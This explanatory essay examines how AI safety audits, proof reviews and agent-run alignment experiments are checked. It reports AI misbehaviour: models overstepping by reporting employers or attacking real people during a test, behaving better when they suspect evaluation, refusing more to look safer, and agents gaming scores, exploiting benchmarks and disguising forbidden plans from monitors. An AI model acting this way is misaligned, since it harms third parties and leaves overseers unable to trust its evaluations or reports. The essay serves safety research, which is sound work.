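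A transcript is enough to confirm what a model did, but working out why takes longer. In Petri's first trial, some models tried to report their fictional employers for wrongdoing. They sometimes did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy. To understand why, Anthropic had to rerun the scenario, changing one detail at a time. Models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and when the company's leaders weren't involved. Anthropic suspects that the models were following the pattern of a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

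An audit that finds nothing is much harder to learn from. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 1,000, there is about a 70% chance that 362 random conversations contain no example. Petri improves the odds by trying to provoke misbehaviour. Treutlein and colleagues' agent produced examples of sabotage even from models that sabotaged blatantly in fewer than 1% of ordinary users' coding sessions, but it had seeds about that kind of work. Nobody can calculate the odds of finding a behaviour that no one thought to write a seed for.

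When red-teamers find no flaws, the result is more convincing the harder they searched, but a thorough search can be expensive. In 2025, Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming a prototype of its safeguards against misuse without finding a universal jailbreak, an attack that gets past the safeguards on nearly any request. That is about a year and a half of full-time work for one person, and it covers only the attacks those experts thought of.

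### Do people or programs find more?

Automated attackers usually succeed more often than people on the same problems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared manual and automated attempts at hacking challenges against language models, and automated attempts had the higher success rate on most of them. Automation did best on challenges that rewarded systematic searching, while manual work sometimes did better on those that called for creativity. Automation may not have caused the higher success rate, since people who can automate an attack may already be better attackers.

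Success rates can mislead in the other direction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open competitions attract many beginners and people who submit the same entry repeatedly, so the average entrant looks much weaker than a skilled one. Programs also make far more attempts than people, often by orders of magnitude, so a low success rate per attempt doesn't mean they are worse than people.

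Cost per success is a fairer comparison than success rate. In a made-up example, a program succeeds once in 1,000 attempts at one cent each, and an expert succeeds once in ten attempts that take 20 minutes each. The expert's success rate is 100 times higher, but each success takes over three hours of the expert's time, while the program's costs $10. The program is only the better choice if something can cheaply pick out its one success from the 1,000 attempts, which again depends on the judge. No published comparison seems to have measured the time people spend checking what automated attackers find.

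The variety of attacks also matters, because 100 successes with the same attack are one finding, and a person may have to read many of them to notice the repetition. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) tested an agent that can use attacks devised by people and propose its own. It succeeded 75% of the time with only the human attacks and 78% with only its own. With both, it succeeded 82% of the time according to the paper's table, or 86% according to its text. Human attacks and the agent's own therefore seem to complement each other a little, though a gain this small could also come from having more attacks to choose from.

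Training an attacker to succeed more often doesn't necessarily make its attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the successful attacks of Qwen3-8B, a small model without this training, were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, though, the more successful ones also found more varied attacks, so a team doesn't always have to trade variety for success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking the mix of attacks alongside their success rate. Tracking both lets a team see when its attacker has stopped finding new attacks, even if the success rate is still rising.

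### Scenarios that look like tests

An auditor model has to make up the users, tools and situations that the target model encounters, and it often makes mistakes. Simulated users behave implausibly, tools return inconsistent results, and opportunities to misbehave are too convenient. The target may then behave well only because it has noticed that it is being tested.

In Petri 2.0, Anthropic tried two ways to make it harder for target models to recognize a test. Researchers rewrote the seed instructions with more background detail, and they added a realism check, in which a second model reviewed each of the auditor's messages and asked for a rewrite if it seemed unrealistic. On Claude models, the new seeds reduced how often the target said it was being tested by a median of 21.7%, the realism check by 37.2%, and the two together by 47.3%. Targets may also notice a test without saying so,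 and Anthropic had no firm evidence of how much the changes helped with that. Meridian Labs leaves the realism check off by default, so teams only benefit from it if they turn it on.

After changes made the tests more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Researchers read the transcripts and found that some models had missed the opportunities to misbehave, because these now came later and were surrounded by routine material. From the scores alone, the drop might have looked like better behaviour.

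Making the auditor's messages more realistic may not stop models from recognising audits. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* gave the auditor a model that imitates real users' messages. Individual messages became harder to tell from real ones, but whole conversations did not, because their harmful subject matter and unnatural course still made them recognisable. Harmful subject matter is especially hard to remove because an audit for harmful behaviour needs some. Anthropic has also found that Claude models often mistake genuinely harmful situations for tests.

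### What if the model suspects a test?

In 96% of the runs in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that idea. Anthropic also uses interpretability tools to look for signs inside the model that the idea of a test influenced a choice. It found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic doesn't report how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to discount a good audit result.

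In one task that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured made a large difference, for better or worse depending on whether the description was true.

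The two results may be consistent, because the line peralice added also said what the benchmark measured, and that may have mattered more than the word "benchmark". If so, a model could look safer than it is when it guesses correctly what an audit is looking for, and more dangerous than it is when it guesses wrongly. The misbehaviour rate in an audit is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in real use.

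It would still be a mistake to dismiss bad behaviour because the model thought nobody real was involved. During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

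A clean audit is much weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test in nearly every conversation. Human review doesn't help much, because a transcript of good behavior looks the same whether the model would also behave well in real use or only does so when it thinks someone is checking.

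## Can AI reviewers find the errors in proofs and research work?

Reviewing a proof avoids one difficulty of auditing a model, because a proof stays the same whether or not anyone is checking it. The reviewer of a formal proof in Lean mainly has to check that the theorem is the right one, but if the proof is in ordinary prose, a person or a model also has to find any gaps in the reasoning.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

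According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line formal version that looks right but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, Lean could accept a very short proof that this version is false. Someone who read only the theorem's name and the message that the proof had passed might think Fermat was wrong.

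Any mathematician who knows Lean would spot this mistake quickly because the statement is only two lines long, but few statements in current research are that short. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. The formal statement of this theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger at Xena has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern.

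Sometimes the formal proof covers only part of a paper. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. By Xena's count, for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, or about one in eight, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader could wrongly assume that a computer had checked the main result of every paper with Lean code.

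Checking a formal proof can also take some effort. The Xena blogger ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

### Are the definitions harder to check than the proof?

Xena argues that the best evidence that the definitions in Axiom's classification are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. If someone had defined one of the groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. This argument is good when mathematicians already believe the theorem and its statement is hard to satisfy by accident.

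Checking proofs in Lean works much less well for safety theorems, where a bad definition can make the proof easier. For example, a theorem might state that the honest side wins a debate between two AI systems. If it defines the human judge as someone who recognises every correct argument, the definition already assumes most of the conclusion. Lean would accept the proof, even though no human judge recognises every correct argument. The assumptions might even contradict each other, in which case the theorem would not apply to any debate.

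Definitions and assumptions are probably the harder part of a safety theorem to check, though this is an inference from mathematics outside safety. A mathematician can compare a formal definition of a group with the one in a textbook, but an honest debater or a fallible human judge has no textbook definition that everyone accepts.

The best-documented review of this sort concerns OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a series of statements by the five experts who reviewed the proof. They conclude that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem OpenAI first offered as the test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The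 reviewers wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited earlier work, which the proof assistant Lean doesn't check.

On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. According to the French news report *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026), they checked the Lean version first and left 1,147 pages for later. Their statements give dates but not how many hours they spent, so we can't include their time in a break-even calculation.

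Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song don't report their hours either. In November, they published a fast, deterministic algorithm for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to their account, quoted in Aaronson (2026), *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came up with the main ideas, and the three researchers carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent roughly two years on the same problem. Even if the checking took months, the AI was clearly net helpful, because the three researchers probably wouldn't have found the algorithm without it.

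Simplifying and clarifying a proof can be a large part of the work. OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems, with a Lean certificate. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Aaronson reports in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra what one part of the construction was supposed to achieve, and the model pieced the answer together from claims all over the paper. A safety team would have the same trouble if it wanted to weaken one of a theorem's assumptions. A certificate would show that the theorem follows from the original assumptions, but the team would need to understand the proof to work out whether the theorem still held under the weaker one.

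The checking may also have to be repeated. Guu (2026), in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*, describes connecting two large formal libraries and warns of "semantic debt", which builds up when people reuse definitions whose meaning nobody has reviewed. An update can change what a theorem means without stopping the code from compiling. A team that builds on such a library should therefore plan to review its definitions regularly.

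AI can give limited help with this review. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), language models compared Lean statements with the original problems. They found most of the mismatches but also raised many false alarms, which people had to sort through. They were better at noticing an explicit difference, such as a wrong definition, than at judging whether the formal version kept the intended meaning. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) adds mechanical checks, including numerical ones, which found many defects that a language model had missed. A numerical check that tries a = b = c = 0 immediately reveals the mistake in the Fermat example.

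### How often do models pass a flawed proof in prose?

Most arguments in safety papers have no formal version, so a reviewer has to read them. Researchers test how well models do this by comparing the models' verdicts with those of human experts.

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had 48 experts and seven judge models grade more than 1,300 AI-written proofs of university-level theorems. The experts passed about two-thirds of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts across the widest range of subjects, but it passed 38% of the proofs they failed. If a team kept only the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed, about one in six would be flawed, compared with one in three of the full set.

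Reviewing is easier with a correct solution to compare against. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) had models grade 200 attempts at Olympiad problems, with a reference solution for each. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass-or-fail decision 85.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Failing every attempt would have given 71.5% agreement, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The best cheap open models did about as well as these two, one of them at about a hundredth of Claude's cost. On the full set of 1,000 attempts, Grayzel also tried passing a proof only if three cheap models all passed it, and about one in seven of those passes was still wrong.

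*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 21 proofs of research-level problems, 10 of which had fatal errors. GPT-5.4 misjudged roughly a quarter of the flawed proofs and roughly a quarter of the sound ones. Sun then built an agent that writes out each step in detail and records the source of every fact it uses. A step that the agent can't fill in counts against the proof.

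| Reviewer | Proofs | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 38% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 40% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Gonzalez and colleagues) | University | 75% | about 2% |
| Three cheap models, all agreeing (Grayzel) | Olympiad, with a reference solution | about 7% | 22% |
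| GPT-5.4 (Sun) | Research | 23% | 24% |
| Step-by-step agent (Sun) | Research | 0 of 10 | 3 of 11 |

(The figures with "about" are calculated from the published pass rates, precision and recall.)

The agent caught every flawed proof, but there were only ten. An agent that missed a quarter of all flawed proofs would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find flaws or gaps, but Sun suspects that it had learned from online discussions of the problems. A new safety result has no online discussion or reference solution.

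The three sound proofs that the agent rejected all relied on conventions that specialists don't write down. In two of them, it objected that a matrix might have zeros on its diagonal. The stated definition allows this, but experts assume it doesn't happen with that kind of matrix. A specialist could probably dismiss the objection in a minute, so such a false alarm wastes much less time than a missed error. A reviewer from outside the specialism might spend an afternoon on the same objection.

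An automatic grader whose average scores closely track experts' can still be unreliable on individual proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a grader's average scores for 14 models correlated with the experts' averages at 0.96 and 0.93 on two sets of problems, but errors on individual proofs largely cancel out in these averages. The paper recommends using the grader alongside human checking when the grade of a particular proof matters, as it does when a safety argument depends on it.

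All these models are now old. None of the studies gives comparable error rates for the best models of late 2026, which are much stronger at mathematics and may also be much better reviewers.

### How much reading does an AI filter save?

Gonzalez and colleagues' experts spent more than 1,000 hours checking the proofs in the study, or about 45 minutes per proof, including second opinions on many of them. This is one of the few records of how long proof checking takes. A research paper would usually take much longer to check.

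Suppose an AI system produces many attempted proofs and only one in 20 is sound. An expert who reads them all has to read 20 for each sound one, which takes 15 hours at 45 minutes each. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give a formula for how many the expert must read if a model filters them first:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − r) / (p(1 − m))

Here p is the share of attempts that are sound, r is the share of flawed attempts the filter rejects, and m is the share of sound attempts it rejects. On research-level proofs, with m held to 5%, a small open model (gpt-oss-120b) rejected 35.9% of the flawed attempts when the filter treated its repeated verdicts on each proof as votes. The expert would then spend around ten hours reading about 14 attempts for each sound proof.

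Nie and colleagues did better with OSVerify, which splits the review into two steps. It first breaks a proof into parts and prompts a model to suggest possible errors in each. It then has the model check separately whether each suggested error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Judging one specific objection was much easier for the model than judging a whole proof. OSVerify rejected 58% of the flawed attempts, which cuts the expert's reading to about nine attempts, or seven hours.

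Across all their tests, Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify sent people 46% fewer flawed proofs than voting did, and 57% fewer after they trained the model that judges the objections. They deliberately used weak models to imitate problems too hard for the reviewer to solve. But they set the cut-off for rejecting a proof using the same proofs they tested on, so the reduction would probably be smaller on new ones. The flawed proofs that get through may also have subtler errors, which would take the expert longer than 45 minutes.

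The filter's mistakes are fairly safe as long as a person reads every proof it passes. A flawed proof that passes wastes the reader's time, and a sound proof that the filter rejects is lost. If the team relies on the filter instead of reading the proofs, it will miss the errors in any flawed proofs that pass, and OSVerify passed 42% of flawed proofs.

An AI reviewer can also help an expert who plans to read the paper anyway. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 OpenAI preprints and found a mistake in each, and human experts confirmed these mistakes. The main conclusions held after corrections. Pointing the expert to a faulty step saves them from searching for it, but they still need to read the rest of the proof if the result matters.

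### Why does an AI reviewer need to run the code?

AI has been used to review research code for longer. In 2024, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than it did alone because they could discard the false ones, though checking each one took time.

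A reviewer that only reads can't tell whether an experiment produces the reported results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) introduces MechEvalAgent, a reviewer that also runs the code. It checks interpretability projects for coherence (whether the code and results support the claims), reproducibility (whether the code runs and a separate attempt gives the same results) and generality (whether the findings hold on a new model, new data or a related task).

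Bai and colleagues tested MechEvalAgent, an AI reviewer, on 30 research projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by people. Human experts reviewed the same projects with the same checklist and took 2.2 hours each on average. The experts agreed with MechEvalAgent on more than 80% of the checklist items. When MechEvalAgent couldn't run code, it failed far too many projects, and agreement dropped to about 45%.

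A research agent studying how a model predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66 for its proposed circuit. MechEvalAgent repeated the analysis and got 0.72. The results differed because the research agent had used only some of the examples. A reader of the report would have had no reason to suspect this, and might even have been reassured by the higher number.

The experts found 87 failures in the 30 projects. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, so it found more in total but missed nearly a quarter of those the experts found. The experts were three of the paper's authors, each project had one expert reviewer, and another group might have found different failures.

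Bai and colleagues timed the experts' reviews but not how long a person takes to check MechEvalAgent's findings. MechEvalAgent found about four failures per project. If confirming each one takes ten minutes, which is a guess, a researcher would spend 40 minutes per project instead of 2.2 hours. This would save about 90 minutes per project, but the researcher would miss the 20 failures across 30 projects that only the experts found. A team about to publish would do better to use both reviews, which finds the most errors but saves no expert time.

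Comparing the two reviews gives a rough estimate of how many failures both missed. MechEvalAgent caught 77% of the failures the experts found. If it caught the same share of all failures, its total of 118 implies that there were about 153. The two reviews together found 138, which leaves about 15 that both missed. This estimate assumes that the failures the experts missed were no harder for MechEvalAgent to catch than the ones they found. If the experts and MechEvalAgent tend to miss the same failures, the true number is higher.

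### Do author and reviewer models share blind spots?

Grayzel's results suggest that different models often miss the same errors. The three cheap judges came from three developers (OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google). Based on their published precision and recall, they individually passed about 18%, 10% and 28% of the flawed proofs. About 45 of the 659 flawed proofs got past all three judges, compared with the three or so expected if their mistakes were independent.

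Some of those 45 may be borderline proofs, or proofs that the human grader marked too strictly. Even so, a team that multiplied the three reviewers' error rates together would expect to miss about one-fifteenth as many errors as it actually does. Three reviewers are still better than one, but the third adds much less than the team would expect.

Gonzalez and colleagues looked for a different problem, favouritism by judges towards proofs from their own developer's models. They found almost none, with differences between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. A judge without this bias could still miss the same errors as its developer's other models. Using a reviewer from another developer is easy and probably sensible, but Grayzel's results suggest it won't remove the shared mistakes.

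Repeating a review may not help either. In Sun's tests, GPT-5.4 and two other set-ups that shared a base model all repeatedly accepted the same flawed proof, which presented false mathematics from an unfamiliar area in a rigorous-looking form. Nie and colleagues found that collecting more votes from one model soon stopped improving its decisions. More votes give a more precise estimate of the model's usual verdict, but they don't correct that verdict when it is wrong.

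Changing how the model reviews seems more promising. OSVerify found a mistake in an earlier version of a paper proving the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem open for more than 50 years. Human reviewers missed the mistake, as did 12 rounds of AI review with two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro. This is a single case, and Nie and colleagues were reporting on their own system. But it fits with Sun's result, in which writing out every step exposed an error that the same base model had repeatedly accepted. After a few clean reviews, a team would probably learn more by asking a model to list possible errors in each small part of the argument than by asking for another review of the whole.

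## What happens when AI agents run whole alignment experiments?

A computer can score the results of some experiments, whereas a person has to read a proof to judge it. If an agent tries 150 methods and the scoring is sound, a person needs to read only the few that scored best. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic let Claude agents run such experiments from first idea to final result.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

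In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem called weak-to-strong supervision (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, using feedback that contains mistakes. Researchers imitate this by having a small, weak model, the teacher, label a set of examples, then training a stronger model, the student, on those labels. They hope the student learns what the task is without copying the teacher's errors.

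The score is the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here the ceiling is the student's accuracy when it trains on correct labels. In a hypothetical case where the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher.

The main task was to judge which of two chatbot replies is better. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents then worked for five more days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 for model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

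The agents weren't much cheaper than the people. At $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid researchers in a later study, 14 eight-hour days would cost about $16,800. The agents got much further, though they started with the researchers' code for the earlier methods.

The agents needed few instructions. Each got a vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas. According to Anthropic, they still reached almost three times the human score, but fell well short of 0.97. Detailed instructions did harm, because when the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents rushed into full training runs instead of testing an idea in a small experiment first.

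### Did the winning methods work elsewhere?

The 0.97 probably overstates how good the method is. Agents could submit answers without limit and see each score, so the test questions also guided their choices. Some agents exploited the scoring more directly, or used accidental patterns in the data instead of learning from the teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each patch. Limiting submissions stopped this only when agents were allowed around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated.

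A better test is whether a method works on data the agents didn't use to develop it. The researchers applied the two best methods from the chat task to judging answers to mathematics problems and computer code, adjusting only the training settings. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still twice the human-tuned score. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on code, because it relied on the student's first guesses, which were poor for code.

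A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, was less successful. The method prompts the student, in several wordings, for its own opinion of each pair of replies and estimates when the teacher is likely to be wrong. It then trains the student on labels that combine the student's and teacher's opinions. The method had scored 0.78 on the small models, but it raised Claude Sonnet 4's result by only half a point, which is within the noise. The model's opinions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they asked for those opinions too simply, so this one trial doesn't rule the method out.

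They also report spending far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. They didn't time either activity, so this is an impression rather than a break-even calculation. A team that wants a method for its own models would also have to pay for trials like the one on Claude Sonnet 4.

### An agent that writes its own test

In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that needs only one example of bad behaviour to start, such as a conversation in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The agent guesses what other conversations would cause the same failure and writes 20 harmful and 20 harmless conversations for each guess. It sets some kinds of conversation aside for testing and trains the model on the rest, adjusting the data mixture and training settings after each attempt. The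 aim was a failure rate below 5% and a loss of no more than 1% on tests of general ability, with as few needless refusals as possible.

A3 worked on sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak in Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. After training, the model was sycophantic in 5.3% of the conversations that A3 had set aside for testing. On a sycophancy benchmark from other researchers, the rate fell from 68% to 42%. That is a real improvement, but someone who saw only A3's own test might think the problem was nearly solved. The two tests contain different questions, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

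The results also depended on the model. Llama 3.1 8B lost its general abilities much more easily, so A3 used ordinary material for 85% of the training data to protect them. Sycophancy then fell by only a little over two percentage points.

### Ten failures and a hidden benchmark

Anthropic's August study kept one benchmark hidden from the agents to reduce the risk of being misled in this way. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They trained open models with two to seven billion parameters, using about 30 minutes on one GPU for each method. They could read each other's results but never saw a test question.

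A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the safety gap it closed. For example, a method that takes a model from 60% to 90% closes three-quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents had three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0.

The agents' final methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held up in audits with Petri.

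Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When Anthropic let a team of agents optimise a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads), the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two others, it closed the gap by 2% and widened it by 12%. Three similar teams working on jailbreaks also improved results on their own benchmark but, on average, made almost no improvement on others.

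### How fair was the comparison with 28 researchers?

For seven of the failures, Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on the topic. They had up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

The people wrote proposals for somebody else to implement, and they couldn't test their ideas or fix what went wrong. A researcher who saw that one benchmark score hadn't changed would presumably have revised the method. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. For these reasons, Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people.

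The agents also had many more chances. Their figure is the best of about 150 methods, compared with roughly four human ideas per failure, and the best of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck. If 150 equally good methods each got 70% of 200 questions right on average, the top score would be eight or nine points too high by chance alone. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this error, and the hidden benchmark is a further safeguard.

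According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the deception gap and human researchers closed 20%. This comparison is easy to misread because the 85% is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A team may not need the top method. Anthropic ran Petri audits on four methods of varying quality for reducing deception, with scores from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. The results for prompt injection were similar. This is weak evidence, because the audits covered only four methods for each failure, but it suggests that the later hours of the search may have improved the benchmark scores more than the models' behaviour.

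### Side effects that passed the checks

The capability checks were lenient. Anthropic rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 or 300 questions per test, that required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. On the instruction-following test, the winning methods lowered the score for all ten failures, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks rule out a collapse but don't show that a model is as capable as before. A company deciding whether to use one of these methods would need larger tests, which would add to the cost.

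Refusing more requests is another easy way for a model to look safer. In a separate week-long experiment on a 32-billion-parameter model, agents worked on ten safety problems at once, and a method was disqualified if it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring method got 48 points but failed this check, so the winner was the best method that passed, with 21.6 points.

Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But in this case the agent was optimising a score from Petri, the same kind of audit that produced the final figure. Anthropic hasn't tested whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, which production models undergo.

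### How Anthropic made checking cheap

Examining all 1,601 methods in the August study would have been impractical for one person. Reading the write-ups alone would take about 270 hours at ten minutes each. Anthropic replaced most of that work with three arrangements.

A separate program scored each trained model an agent submitted and gave the agent the results. File permissions prevented the agent from reading the hidden benchmark. This setup blocks some of the tricks from April, when agents submitted their own answers and could adjust them one at a time.

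Before training, each agent also had to write a short paper with the reason for the method, the data and the settings, but no results. The system then froze the text so the agent couldn't later invent an explanation to fit a lucky score. Readers can later see what the agent expected to happen.

Finally, Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each run and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied behaviour from a stronger model. Another check rejected methods whose code differed from the paper in any way that mattered. Any later change to the code required new approval.

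After the runs, Claude models searched the records, including the agents' written reasoning, for cheating. They found it in 39 of the 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent had rerun the same method hoping to get a better score by chance. Others had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none became a reported result.

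The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors found. The same model did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so some tricks may have looked acceptable at every stage. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### What does $4 an hour leave out?

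Anthropic estimates that an agent costs roughly $4 an hour, while it paid its human researchers $150 an hour. If five agents ran for 6.4 hours, beating the best human idea cost about $130 in model use, while a single human idea cost up to $1,200.

The $4 covers only the language model. It excludes the GPUs that trained and tested each method, whereas the $22 an hour in the April study included training. It also excludes the work people did before the agents started. For each benchmark it considered, Anthropic's team read about 25 questions and 25 model responses by hand. Each of the ten failures had four to six benchmarks, including the hidden one, so the team read about 2,000 to 3,000 items for these benchmarks. At a minute each, which is a guess, the reading would take 33 to 50 hours and cost $5,000 to $7,500. The language model cost at most $9,600 for all ten failures, so preparing the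 benchmarks may have cost nearly as much as running the agents on them. That estimate doesn't include designing the system, reading about the benchmarks or inspecting those that the team rejected.

Most of this is a fixed cost. A team that reuses the benchmarks on its next model can spread the cost over both projects. Anthropic has also released its system for others to use. But the benchmarks become less useful over time, because a test that a small model fails may be too easy for a better one.

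The success rate matters much less here than it did for feature labels. The break-even rule assumes that a reviewer checks every output, but here a program discards the bad methods and a person checks only the highest-scoring one. An agent whose ideas fail 95% of the time can therefore still be net helpful. A flaw in the scoring does much more harm, because agents are very likely to find it in 150 attempts. People chose what to measure in these studies, but Bowkis and colleagues expect flaws to be harder to spot once agents also invent the measures.

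Neither study reports how many hours people spent setting up the experiments or reading the results. Both used models that Anthropic has since replaced, and no one seems to have repeated either study with late-2026 models.

### Agents that find what they expect

Many experiments don't produce a score that answers the research question. Somebody has to decide which comparison to make, which data to leave out and how to interpret the results, and an agent's expectations can influence each choice.

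Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, tested this by giving agents identical data with different labels. In one task, agents analyzed 20,000 invented medical records in which an exposure raised the risk of throat cancer. Yang labeled the exposure as alcohol, "exposure X" or COVID-19 vaccination. Other tasks concerned election fraud and military forecasts. Yang ran four agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 1,800 times in total. In all three areas, the agents were most likely to report an effect when it fit their existing beliefs and least likely when it contradicted them.

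In the medical data, some variables, such as follow-up visits, described what happened after the exposure, and correcting for them makes the exposure look less harmful. Some agents ran more analyses or made different choices about these corrections depending on the label. Yang considers this suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning, or searching or judging selectively to protect a belief. The differences shrank but didn't disappear when the instructions specified what to estimate and which variables came later.

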